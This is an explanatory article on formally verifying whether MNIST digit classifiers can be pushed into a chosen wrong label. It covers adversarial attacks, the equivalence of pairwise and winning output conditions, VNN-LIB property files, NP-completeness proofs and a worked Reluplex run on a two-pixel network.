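# Verifying targeted misclassification of MNIST digits

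## What are MNIST, targeted adversarial examples and formal verification?

A neural network that classifies handwritten digits takes in an image and returns one of ten labels. Someone who knows the network's weights can usually alter an image of a 7 so slightly that people still see a 7 but the network returns a 3. Verifying targeted misclassification means determining whether such an alteration exists for a given network, image, wrong label and limit on how much each pixel may change. The result is either an altered image that gets the chosen wrong label or a mathematical proof that no allowed image does. Much of the research on this question uses MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digit images.

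### The digits and a small classifier

MNIST contains 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each showing a digit from 0 to 9 in 28 by 28 greyscale pixels. Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges assembled it in the 1990s from two sets of handwriting collected by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), one from Census Bureau employees and one from high-school students. NIST had meant the employees' digits for training and the students' messier ones for testing. The M stands for "modified" because the three researchers mixed the two sets.

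The collection was free, clean and small enough for an ordinary computer, and so many people used it that new results had plenty of old ones to stand beside. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, called it one of the most common toy datasets in computer vision. For verification the small size matters more than it does elsewhere. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, wrote that the sound methods of their day could cope with only a few hundred units. On MNIST that is enough for a decent classifier: theirs had fewer than 100 hidden units and still got 97% of digits right. (Whether proofs about so easy a dataset tell us much about other classifiers is a separate dispute.)

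Their network takes as input a list x of 784 pixel values, scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The first layer has 24 units. Each unit multiplies every pixel by a weight and adds up the products and a constant called the bias. It then applies a ReLU, a function that leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The layer therefore computes h = max(0, Wx + b), where W holds 24 × 784 = 18,816 weights, nearly all of the network's 20,000 or so. Each later layer does the same to the outputs of the layer before, except that the last has no ReLU. The last layer produces ten numbers, the logits, written Z(x)₀ to Z(x)₉, and the label with the highest logit is the prediction. Most classifiers also turn the logits into probabilities with a function called softmax, but softmax keeps their order, so a verifier can ignore it.

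Apart from the ReLUs, the network only multiplies by constants and adds. As long as no ReLU switches between its two cases, each logit is a linear function of the pixels.

### How large is a small change?

Three distances between an original image x and an altered image x′ turn up throughout the literature. They can rank the same two changes in opposite orders:

| Distance | Definition | One pixel from black to white | All 784 pixels by 0.1 |
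|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | sum of the changes to all pixels | 1 | 78.4 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 1 | 2.8 |
| L-infinity | largest change to any one pixel | 1 | 0.1 |

The limit on the distance is written ε. Most MNIST verification uses L-infinity, so ε = 0.1 lets every pixel change by up to a tenth of the full range. Stored pixels are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a tenth of the range is 25.5, which in practice allows a change of at most 25 grey levels. A pixel at 200 can end up anywhere from 175 to 225, and a black pixel can only get lighter. All the images within the limit form the L-infinity ball of radius ε around the original. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, caution that no such distance matches human perception perfectly, and they decline to pick a best one.

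### Targeted adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first reported adversarial examples in image classifiers and coined the term. They posed the problem in its targeted form: given an image x and a target label l, find the smallest change r, measured by L2, such that the network assigns l to x + r and every pixel stays between 0 and 1. They called the exact problem hard, so they approximated the solution with a standard optimiser, which found adversarial examples for every network and image they tried.

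Their MNIST results show why nobody had found these images by chance. Random sampling around a digit will almost never hit one, even when every digit has one nearby. One network, with two hidden layers of 200 units, had a test error of 1.54%. Adversarial alterations averaging 0.065 per pixel (root mean square) reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1, which is larger, caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 4.3% of images.

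A targeted adversarial example must receive a particular wrong label chosen in advance, while an untargeted one may receive any wrong label. A 7 has nine possible targets, and an untargeted attack succeeds if it reaches any of them. Untargeted attacks are therefore easier to carry out and harder to defend against. A proof that a 7 cannot be misclassified as a 3 does not rule out its being misclassified as a 9. Some targets require much smaller changes to the image than others, so Carlini and Wagner report results for the easiest target, the hardest, and one chosen at random.

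### Two ways to search for a 3

A gradient attack adjusts the image while holding the network's weights fixed, the reverse of training. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts at a random point in the ball around the 7. It computes a loss, which shrinks as the network gets closer to labelling the image 3, and the gradient of that loss, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would reduce it. PGD then moves every pixel a small step α in the direction that reduces the loss. It resets any pixel that is more than ε from its original value, or outside the range 0 to 1, to the nearest allowed value, and repeats the cycle. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) uses 40 steps of 0.01 for a run on MNIST. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made an untargeted version standard in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017).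 Its steps raise the loss of the true label instead. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They also acknowledged that there might be isolated points with much higher loss that gradient methods would not find.

The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed ball. It looks for the nearest image with the target label, by minimising

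distance(x, x′) + c · f(x′), where f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ 3 of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)₃ , 0 ).

The term f is positive as long as some other label outscores the 3, and it reaches zero once the 3 ties the highest of them. The constant c weights f against distance, and a binary search finds a small c for which the attack still succeeds. A change of variables keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. The attack then rounds pixels to whole grey levels, which can undo a very slight alteration, so Carlini and Wagner count a success only if it still works after rounding. They tried seven versions of f. The best and worst differed by a factor of three in quality, and the worst was the loss that earlier papers had mostly used.

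Both methods descend from a starting point, so they can stop at a local minimum even when a closer adversarial image exists. Carlini and colleagues later measured how far such results fall short of the closest adversarial image.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Defensive distillation trains one network, then trains a second on the first one's softened output probabilities. It cut the success rate of known attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016) found in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that distillation makes the inputs to the softmax so large that the standard attack fails to find the adversarial images that still exist. They scaled those inputs back, made two other minor changes, and obtained targeted misclassification on 96.4% of MNIST images while changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Their stronger attacks soon reached 100%.

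The same thing happened on a larger scale in 2018. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The defences' designers claimed that all nine could withstand an attacker who knows the network, but offered no proofs. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker. A defence might, for instance, clean up the image with a filter that has no usable derivative, so that PGD has no gradient to follow. Athalye and colleagues ran such a filter normally in the forward direction but treated it as leaving the image unchanged when computing gradients. With this and two other techniques, they broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. Mądry's method, which trains the network on PGD's own adversarial images, held up. They point out that a defender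 has to show that no attack succeeds, because an attacker needs only one.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how Tramèr and colleagues later broke another thirteen defences, published between 2018 and 2020, with similar tailor-made attacks. An attack's reported success needs checking too. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) showed that an attack on one new defence had changed images by about 83/255, when the agreed limit was 8/255. The attackers then amended their code, saving the altered images to disk and testing them with a separate script. The amended text of *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) still reports success on more than 85% of images from CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs. A standard battery of attacks had succeeded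 on only 52%, which on its own would have made the defence look far better than it was.

### Proof over all allowed images

Formal verification considers every allowed image instead of searching for a single bad one. The user describes the network, the ball of allowed images and the unwanted outcome (3 gets the highest score) as mathematical constraints, and a solver determines whether any image meets them all. The verdict is SAT (satisfiable) if such an image exists, which means the network can be fooled, and UNSAT if none does. A SAT verdict should come with a witness, the concrete image, which anyone can check by measuring its distance from the original and running it through the network. UNSAT has no such quick check, so the user relies on the solver's reasoning.

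A verifier is sound if it never returns a proof when an adversarial example exists, and complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a witness. A sound but incomplete verifier will sometimes answer "unknown", typically because it replaced the network's exact behaviour with a looser description that is quicker to reason about. PGD can find a witness but can never return UNSAT, however long it runs.

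Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of 39 verification methods, observe that verifying a neural network is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Designers therefore usually give up soundness, completeness or a reasonable running time. Early tools mostly gave up the running time. Later ones more often gave up completeness, because failing to prove a true property does less harm than accepting a false proof.

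*Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) shows how much the choice of measure matters. It distinguishes the share of images for which a verifier proves a property, the share on which PGD fails to break it, and the share of random samples that satisfy it. One property requires that a small change to the image move the network's outputs by no more than a set amount. On Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in MNIST's format, random sampling gave a score of 100% for this property, but the verifier Marabou could prove it for 0.5% of the test images on a network with ordinary training.

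### The first verifiers for image classifiers

The earliest entry in the survey by Meng and colleagues is a 2010 tool by Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella, which predates the discovery of adversarial images. It translated an entire network into constraints for a solver and handled a network with three hidden units.

*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) was among the first papers to try to verify image classifiers of a realistic size. Its MNIST network had 600,810 parameters and an accuracy above 99%. The paper's tool, DLV, makes the search finite by checking whether the label changes at any point on a grid around the original image, or around the values the image produces in a hidden layer. It then moves to the next layer and refines the grid there. DLV passes the reasoning steps to Z3, a general-purpose solver for satisfiability modulo theories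 (SMT), which combines logical search with arithmetic.

One of their test images was a 7. A one-step gradient attack changed its label to 9, but only at ε = 0.4. An attack that strongly alters a few pixels changed the label to 3, as did DLV. DLV's L2 distance was slightly smaller (0.14 against 0.17 on their scale).

When DLV finds the same label at every grid point, this guarantees the same label throughout the region only if the steps are small enough that no label change between neighbouring points can be missed. Huang and colleagues concede that computing such steps is impractical. In their example of a network with two inputs, nine grid points around the input all received the same label although the region contained points with other labels, and DLV detected these only after moving to the first hidden layer. On MNIST, DLV certified some images as safe when it could change up to 40 of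 the first layer's 21,632 values, each by one unit up or down. To handle even that many combinations, it splits the values into groups and assumes that the groups act independently. DLV goes further than PGD, which follows single paths through the ball, but it falls well short of a proof about every image in the ball.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, which replaced the grid with continuous pixel values and handled ReLUs exactly. They demonstrated it on networks with 300 ReLUs. In a later revision of their paper, Huang and colleagues doubted that a method that encodes the full network could reach practical sizes, and pointed out that the MNIST network has 630,016 ReLUs. Other researchers took up the problem anyway. Of the 39 methods in the survey, three date from before 2017 and thirteen from 2018 alone.

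## How is a targeted misclassification question written for a solver?

A solver receives the ball, the network and the unwanted outcome as equations and inequalities whose unknowns are the altered pixels. Together with a time limit, these form an instance. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), who organise a yearly contest between verifiers, use the word this way in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, where they give the example of an MNIST classifier with one input image, one value of ε and one timeout.

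### Pixels, network, output

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, define the allowed images as the overlap between the ball around the original and the set of valid images. If xᵢ is a pixel of the original, its altered value x′ᵢ must satisfy

max(0, xᵢ − ε) ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ min(1, xᵢ + ε).

Restricting pixel values to at least 0 matters on MNIST because most pixels are black. Without this limit, a solver could return a witness with negative pixels, which is not a valid image.

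The pixels in these constraints are real numbers, while stored pixels are whole grey levels. An UNSAT verdict therefore covers every image that a file could hold, as well as infinitely many with pixel values between grey levels. A witness may also have such values, and the user then has to round them and test the image again.

The network is written as the equations of its layers, with the altered image x′ as input. The first hidden layer has z = Wx′ + b and h = max(0, z), and so on up to the logits. The pixel values determine all the other values, so these equations don't rule out any image. The solver needs them because it works with whole sets of images at once and has to derive limits on the logits from the limits on the pixels. Every constraint is linear except the max.

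### Outscoring the 7 and outscoring everything

For the network to read the altered image as a 3, nine inequalities must hold at the same image:

Z(x′)₃ ≥ Z(x′)ₖ for every k other than 3.

This is the winning condition. The pairwise condition keeps only one of the nine, Z(x′)₃ ≥ Z(x′)₇.

Any image that meets the winning condition also meets the pairwise one, since 7 is one of the labels whose scores 3 must at least match. So an UNSAT verdict on the pairwise condition proves that the network labels no allowed image as 3. A SAT verdict is weaker because it only yields an image on which 3 scores at least as high as 7, and the network may well label that image as 9.

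For untargeted robustness the difference disappears. Some allowed image meets the pairwise condition for some wrong label if and only if some allowed image meets the winning condition for some wrong label. One direction is immediate, because winning includes matching the 7. For the other, suppose that at some image x′ a wrong label j scores at least as high as 7. Let m be the wrong label with the highest logit at x′. Then

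Z(x′)ₘ ≥ Z(x′)ⱼ ≥ Z(x′)₇,

and by choice m scores at least as high as all the other wrong labels too. So m meets the winning condition at the same image. ∎

The proof keeps the image but may change the label from j to m. This change matters if the question is whether the 7 can be misread as j in particular, but not if the question is whether it can be misread at all.

### A network small enough to work by hand

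Take a network with two pixels x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1, and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1).

Its three logits are A = h₁, B = h₂ and C = 0.5·h₂ + 0.15. The original image is (0.6, 0.4), and the prediction there is A.

| Image | Distance from original (L-infinity) | A | B | C | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.15 | A |
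| (0.575, 0.425) | 0.025 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | A and C tie |
| (0.6, 0.5) | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | C |
| (0.75, 0.55) | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | B and C tie |
| (0.76, 0.56) | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.31 | B |

The table shows that certain outcomes are possible at certain distances. Showing that nothing closer would do takes an argument about the whole ball.

*Target C.* A − C equals x₁ − x₂ − 0.15 while h₂ is zero, and 0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ + 0.35 while h₂ is positive. Both expressions are 0.05 at the original image. Both can fall by at most 2ε, when x₁ drops by ε and x₂ rises by ε (ε + ε in the first case, 0.5ε + 1.5ε in the second). So C cannot equal A until ε = 0.025, when the two are equal at (0.575, 0.425). B is 0 there, so C also meets the winning condition.

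In the pairwise question with target B, B − A = 2x₂ − 1 when both hidden units are positive, so B equals A once x₂ reaches 0.5, a change of 0.10. If either unit is at zero, B can equal A only when A is also zero. That requires x₁ ≤ x₂, which means moving both pixels by 0.10 to close the initial gap of 0.2. The threshold is ε = 0.10 in every case.

For target B to win, it must also match C. Since B − C = 0.5·h₂ − 0.15, h₂ must reach 0.3. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 1 is 0 at the original input and can rise by at most 2ε, so the threshold is ε = 0.15. Only the input (0.75, 0.55) works at that ε.

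For any ε from 0.10 up to but not including 0.15, the solver correctly returns SAT for the pairwise query for B, even though the network never predicts B in the ball. Its witness might be (0.6, 0.5), a valid untargeted adversarial example that the network labels C. Running the witness through the network shows that its label isn't B, and the user can then repeat the query with the full winning condition. The pairwise threshold of 0.10 is still a valid lower bound on the change needed to get the label B.

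### Ties

At ε = 0.025, labels A and C tie. Whether a tie counts as misclassification depends on the choice between ≥ and >, and the literature is inconsistent. Tjeng and colleagues call a network robust at an image if the true label's probability "exceeds that of every other label", which a tie would violate. However, their constraint for a counterexample requires the true label to score strictly lower than some other label, so a tie would count as robust.

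*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) reproduces an MNIST specification in a language called Vehicle. The specification requires the true label's score to be strictly greater than all the others for every perturbation within ε that leaves a valid image, so a tie violates robustness.

Allowing ties in the counterexample (≥) is the cautious choice, because an UNSAT result then excludes ties as well. It also means a closest counterexample exists. With strict inequalities, C wins at every ε above 0.025 but not at 0.025, so there is no smallest ε. Strict inequalities also break the equivalence proof, because at (0.75, 0.55) both B and C outscore A but neither is the sole winner.

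Deployed software has to output a label even when labels tie, and common implementations return the first tied label in the list. Exact ties are rare among ordinary images but less rare among witnesses, because solvers for linear constraints tend to return points on the edge of the permitted region.

### Output conditions that are not about labels

Some papers use "robustness" for a different property. Casadio and colleagues compare four versions. Classification robustness, the version discussed so far, requires the correct label to keep the highest score throughout the ball. "Strong" classification robustness requires the softmax probability of the correct label to stay above a constant η, such as 0.52. If η is above 0.5, no other label can score higher, so the strong version implies the ordinary one. If η is 0.4, an image of a 7 that gets 0.42 for 7 and 0.45 for 3 passes despite being misclassified.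 A threshold of 0.52 can also reject a correct classification, such as when 7 gets 0.4 and every other label gets less than 0.3.

The remaining two versions ignore labels. Standard robustness is the limit on output movement described earlier, and Lipschitz robustness makes that limit proportional to the change in the image. Neither determines whether the network can misclassify a 7 as a 3, because a tiny change in the outputs can swap two labels whose scores are close. Verification results can differ widely between versions. For one Fashion-MNIST network trained for Lipschitz robustness, the verifier Marabou proved standard robustness on 100% of test images, classification robustness on 34%, and Lipschitz robustness on none.

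### The file that the solver reads

Most verifiers accept a common format, VNN-LIB. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, describe its design. The network sits in one file, in the widely used ONNX format for trained models. The property sits in another, in the notation of SMT-LIB, an existing language for SMT solvers. The property file refers to pixels and logits by name, here X_0 to X_783 and Y_0 to Y_9, with the operator written before its arguments. A pixel that starts at 0.8, with ε = 0.1, needs two lines:

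```
(assert (>= X_300 0.7))
(assert (<= X_300 0.9))
```

A whole image needs 1,568 such lines. For the target label 3, the winning condition adds nine more, which must all hold together:

```
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_3))
(assert (<= Y_1 Y_3))
(assert (<= Y_2 Y_3))
(assert (<= Y_4 Y_3))
(assert (<= Y_5 Y_3))
(assert (<= Y_6 Y_3))
(assert (<= Y_7 Y_3))
(assert (<= Y_8 Y_3))
(assert (<= Y_9 Y_3))
```

The pairwise condition is the seventh of these lines alone. Untargeted robustness of the 7 is a disjunction over the nine wrong labels:

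```
(assert (or (<= Y_7 Y_0) (<= Y_7 Y_1) (<= Y_7 Y_2)
            (<= Y_7 Y_3) (<= Y_7 Y_4) (<= Y_7 Y_5)
            (<= Y_7 Y_6) (<= Y_7 Y_8) (<= Y_7 Y_9)))
```

Single inequalities suffice inside the disjunction because of the equivalence proved above.

All three files describe counterexamples, which the user hopes not to find. Kaulen and colleagues state the contest's convention that a specification defines counterexamples, so UNSAT means that the property holds and SAT means that the network violates it. Specifications take this form because people think of robustness as a claim about all images ("if x′ is in the ball, then 7 wins"), while solvers look for one assignment of values. Cordeiro and colleagues complain that VNN-LIB leaves the user to negate the claim by hand.

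It is easy to negate "7 outscores all nine other digits" incorrectly. The correct negation is "at least one of the nine scores at least as high as 7". If someone flips the nine inequalities but keeps them joined by "and", the file describes an image on which every wrong label scores at least as high as the true one. In the toy network that first happens at ε = 0.10, so at ε = 0.05 the solver would return UNSAT for the faulty file, an apparent proof of robustness, even though C is already reachable at ε = 0.025.

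A user could also forget the negation entirely. Demarchi and colleagues describe the output condition as a safe zone that the network must stay inside, which is the opposite of its meaning in the contest. If a file contained the safe zone, the solver would return SAT at every ε, because the unaltered image satisfies it.

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) traces such ambiguities to the first version's lack of a formal syntax or semantics. Solvers had implemented incompatible variants of the language. Version 2.0 defines a query as satisfiable if some input makes all the assertions true at once, so the search for a single image is now part of the standard. It also gives arrays their actual shape, so the pairwise condition for a network with a 1 by 10 output becomes `(assert (<= Y[0,7] Y[0,3]))`. The user must also declare number types. The type `real` lets a solver treat the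 network's arithmetic as exact even though the deployed program rounds, and this discrepancy can make a proof wrong. The announcement, *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, lists parsers for C++, Python, Julia and Agda to help developers of existing solvers switch.

### From yes or no to a distance

A solver that returns SAT or UNSAT for a fixed ε can also be used to measure how far the 7 is from becoming a 3. The balls are nested, so a witness for one ε is a witness for every larger ε, and the result changes from UNSAT to SAT only once as ε grows. The value of ε where it changes is the minimum distortion for that target, which binary search approximates.

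Carlini and colleagues set δmin to 0 and δmax to the distance of a targeted adversarial example that the Carlini-Wagner attack has already found. They then query the solver at the midpoint, raising δmin to the midpoint if the verdict is UNSAT and lowering δmax if it is SAT. They stop when the two are less than 0.001 apart and report δmax. Each image needs nine such searches, one per target label.

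Suppose an attack on the toy network has found (0.8, 0.6) for target B, at distance 0.2. With the winning condition, the query at 0.1 is UNSAT, 0.15 is SAT, 0.125 is UNSAT, 0.1375 is UNSAT, and so on. After eight queries the interval is shorter than 0.001 and the search returns 0.15. With the pairwise condition, the first query, at 0.1, would already be SAT, and the search would return 0.10, which is a third too low. The minimum distortion reported for target B therefore depends on which output condition the queries use.

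Tjeng and colleagues use a single run of a mixed-integer solver instead of a binary search. The solver minimises the distance while requiring the predicted label to be in a chosen set of targets.

### Why no known method is always fast

Two terms from complexity theory help describe how hard these queries are. A problem is in the class NP if every instance whose answer is yes has a short certificate that a computer can check in time polynomial in the size of the instance. It is NP-complete if every other problem in NP also translates into it. Most computer scientists doubt that any NP-complete problem can be solved in polynomial time.

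Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, claimed that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete when the constraints on its inputs and outputs are linear. Their proof of hardness starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies all the clauses. Katz and colleagues turn any such formula into a network. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not p" becomes 1 − p, which needs no ReLU. A clause with the values q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

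y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

which is 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 if none is. The ReLU stops y from exceeding 1 when several are true. The last unit adds up the clauses, and the output condition requires the total to equal the number of clauses. If the inputs are all 0 or 1, a solver that finds a witness has found a satisfying assignment.

But inputs to a network are continuous. To force them close to 0 or 1, Katz and colleagues attached a small gadget to each input x, which computes

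max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

for a tiny constant ε (unrelated to the size of a ball), and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that the gadget doesn't work. At x = 2ε the result is 0, which is within the limits. In fact every x between 0 and 1 passes.

The damage is easy to see. Take the eight clauses that contain p, q and r with every combination of "not". No assignment satisfies all eight. Now set all three inputs to 0.5. Every literal is worth 0.5, each clause adds up to 1.5, and each y comes out as 1. The network query is SAT for a formula that is unsatisfiable. Sälzer and Lange replaced the gadget with

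max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½,

which is the distance of x from one half, less one half. It equals zero only at 0 and 1, so requiring zero repairs the reduction. Katz and colleagues made a slightly different repair in a longer version of their paper.

The proof of the other half of the claim, that the problem is in NP, also had a gap. Katz and colleagues used the input as the certificate, which can be checked by running it through the network and looking at the output. But a real number can have infinitely many digits, and they gave no argument that a short input always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead use one bit per ReLU, recording whether it passes its input on or outputs zero. Once those bits are fixed, every constraint is linear, so linear programming takes polynomial time to find a solution or show that there is none.

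The toy network has two ReLUs, each with a positive or zero output, so there are four combinations. B can win only if h₂ is positive, which eliminates two of them. The linear program then has a solution when ε is at least 0.15 if h₁ is positive, or at least 0.25 if h₁ is zero. Checking every combination takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded. The difficulty comes from the number of combinations, which grows as 2ⁿ for n ReLUs.

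Sälzer and Lange prove that verification is hard even for a network with one hidden layer, one output and inputs between 0 and 1. The network's output y never exceeds n/2, where n is the number of variables in the encoded formula, and reaches n/2 only if the formula is satisfiable. Adding a second logit fixed at n/2 turns this into a misclassification question. The starting image is uniformly grey, where y is 0 and the fixed logit wins, and each pixel may change by up to ε = 0.5. The label for y can then tie for the highest logit if and only if the formula is satisfiable. With larger weights in the first layer, the same construction would work for a smaller ε.

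### Worst cases and ordinary digits

The NP-completeness proof uses networks built from logical formulas, which differ from networks trained to read handwriting. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so it does not establish that typical instances are hard or how long a solver needs for a typical image of a 7.

There can be far fewer cases to check than the worst case suggests, because only unstable ReLUs, whose input can be negative or positive within the allowed changes, multiply them. In the toy network at ε = 0.05, the input to h₁ stays between 0.1 and 0.3, so its ReLU never switches, while the input to h₂ ranges from −0.1 to 0.1. This leaves two cases out of four. Tjeng and colleagues checked the MNIST test set at ε = 0.1 on a convolutional network trained to make proofs easier. Their solver finished every image within the time limit, took 3.5 seconds per image on average, and needed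 no search over cases for the median image.

Katz and colleagues report that a solver that treats every ReLU as an either-or choice runs into the exponential blow-up in practice and can handle only very small networks. Reluplex avoids most of these choices, but it can still take much longer on a wider ball. On one of their aircraft collision-avoidance networks, it took 6 seconds to prove that the advice was constant around one input for ε = 0.01, 221 seconds for ε = 0.025, and just over four hours for ε = 0.1.

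## How do SMT solvers decide whether a target label is reachable?

An SMT solver has two components. One makes either-or choices and backtracks when a combination of them fails. The other, the theory solver, checks whether the arithmetic constraints that come with the current choices have a common solution. In a ReLU network, each choice sets a unit with input b and output f to either on (b ≥ 0 and f = b) or off (b ≤ 0 and f = 0). Once every unit is set, only linear constraints remain.

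### Why trying every pattern fails

A general-purpose solver such as Z3 can take the query directly, with each ReLU written as "if b ≥ 0 then f = b, else f = 0". But until the solver picks one side of that condition, the theory solver has no constraint linking b and f. The theory solver can therefore rarely find a contradiction before a side has been picked for most units, and n unstable units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. The solver may find a witness early by luck, but it must rule out every combination before it can return UNSAT.

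The small MNIST network of Carlini and colleagues has 24 units in each hidden layer. If the ball around a 7 leaves all 24 units of the first layer unstable, that layer alone has 16.8 million patterns. At a hundredth of a second per pattern, checking them all takes almost two days. If all 24 units of a second layer are also unstable, checking every combination takes about 90,000 years.

Katz and colleagues gave four general SMT solvers eight easy queries about aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs. Each query tested whether one output could reach a certain value, and in all eight it could. With a four-hour limit per query, Z3 and CVC4 solved none, and Yices and MathSAT solved two each. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Its handling of ReLUs explains only part of that gap, because the general solvers used exact arithmetic and Reluplex used faster floating-point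 arithmetic.

### Simplex with broken ReLUs

Reluplex builds on simplex, a standard method for solving linear constraints. Simplex gives every variable a value and keeps a list of equations, each of which expresses one "basic" variable in terms of the "non-basic" ones. It proceeds by two operations, updates and pivots. An update changes the value of a non-basic variable and recalculates the basic ones so that the equations still hold. A pivot rewrites an equation so that a basic and a non-basic variable swap roles.

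During the search, variables may take values outside their upper and lower limits. If a basic variable is too low, Simplex searches its equation for a non-basic variable that can change, within its own limits, in a direction that raises the basic one. If it finds one, it pivots and updates the values. If there is none, the equation can't give a higher value within the limits, so the constraints have no solution.

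Reluplex treats b and f as two separate variables and allows f ≠ max(0, b) for a while, just as simplex allows values outside their limits. It repeats these steps:

1. Bring every variable within its limits by pivots and updates. If that is impossible, the current case is UNSAT.
2. Look for a pair with f ≠ max(0, b). If there is none, return SAT with the pixel values as the witness.
3. Repair one broken pair, either by setting f to max(0, b) or by setting b to f. This may push other variables outside their limits, so go back to step 1.
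4. If the same pair has already needed five repairs or preparatory pivots, split instead: solve one copy of the problem with b ≥ 0 and another with b ≤ 0.

Katz and colleagues found the number five by experiment. The idea is to spend splits only on the few units that cause trouble.

### A run on the toy network

In the two-pixel network from earlier, the solver must decide whether B can score at least as high as A at ε = 0.12. The ball allows x₁ from 0.48 to 0.72 and x₂ from 0.28 to 0.52. The ReLU inputs are b₁ = x₁ − x₂ and b₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1, the outputs are f₁ (logit A) and f₂ (logit B), and the margin m = f₂ − f₁ must be at least 0. Katz and colleagues start all variables at zero, but the run is shorter if the pixels start at the original image.

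| Move | x₁, x₂ | b₁, f₁ | b₂, f₂ | m | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.20, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | f₁ should be 0.20 |
| Set f₁ to 0.20 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0, 0 | −0.20 | m is below 0 |
| Raise m to 0 by raising f₂ | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0, 0.20 | 0 | b₂ and f₂ disagree |
| Set b₂ to 0.20 by raising x₂ | 0.60, 0.60 | 0, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0 | x₂ is above 0.52 |
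| Lower x₂ to 0.52 and b₂ with it | 0.60, 0.52 | 0.08, 0.20 | 0.12, 0.20 | 0 | both pairs disagree |
| Set f₁ to 0.08, which lowers f₂ | 0.60, 0.52 | 0.08, 0.08 | 0.12, 0.08 | 0 | f₂ should be 0.12 |
| Set f₂ to 0.12 | 0.60, 0.52 | 0.08, 0.08 | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.04 | nothing |

The fourth row also violates the first ReLU pair, but the solver fixes violated limits before violated ReLUs. The second pair took two repairs and two preparatory pivots. A third repair would have triggered a split, but the solver found its witness first.

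At (0.60, 0.52), the logits are A = 0.08, B = 0.12 and C = 0.21, so the network labels this witness C, which is consistent with the pairwise condition.

### How tighter bounds remove cases

The equations also bound each variable, whatever its current value. If B must match C, then f₂ must be at least 0.3. A unit with an output above zero is on, so b₂ = f₂ ≥ 0.3. But b₂ can be at most 0.72 + 0.52 − 1 = 0.24. The winning query for B is therefore UNSAT at ε = 0.12, and the solver needs no repair or split to prove it.

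The pairwise query at ε = 0.09 takes a longer chain. Now x₁ lies between 0.51 and 0.69 and x₂ between 0.31 and 0.49.

- b₁ is at least 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02, so the first unit is on and f₁ ≥ 0.02.
- Since m ≥ 0, f₂ is at least as large as f₁, so f₂ ≥ 0.02 and the second unit is on too.
- With both units on, m = b₂ − b₁ = 2x₂ − 1, which is at most −0.02. This contradicts m ≥ 0.

Knowing that the first unit is on determined the state of the second. On the collision-avoidance networks, Katz and colleagues often needed to split on only about 10% of the ReLUs before chains of such deductions fixed the rest. They report at most 69 nested splits, on networks with 300 ReLUs. The search can still be long. Proving one property on 41 of these networks took 1.5 million splits and more than four days of computing time.

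The solver can also use contradictions to skip parts of the search. Suppose it has made eight nested splits and finds that some variable's lower limit now exceeds its upper limit. If this contradiction follows from the fifth split, splits six to eight did not contribute to it, so the solver can undo all three at once instead of trying their other sides.

### Why the answers are right in exact arithmetic

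Reluplex returns SAT when all the values lie within their limits and every ReLU pair agrees. Those values also satisfy the original query, because pivots rewrite the equations in an equivalent form, updates keep the equations true, and limits only get tighter.

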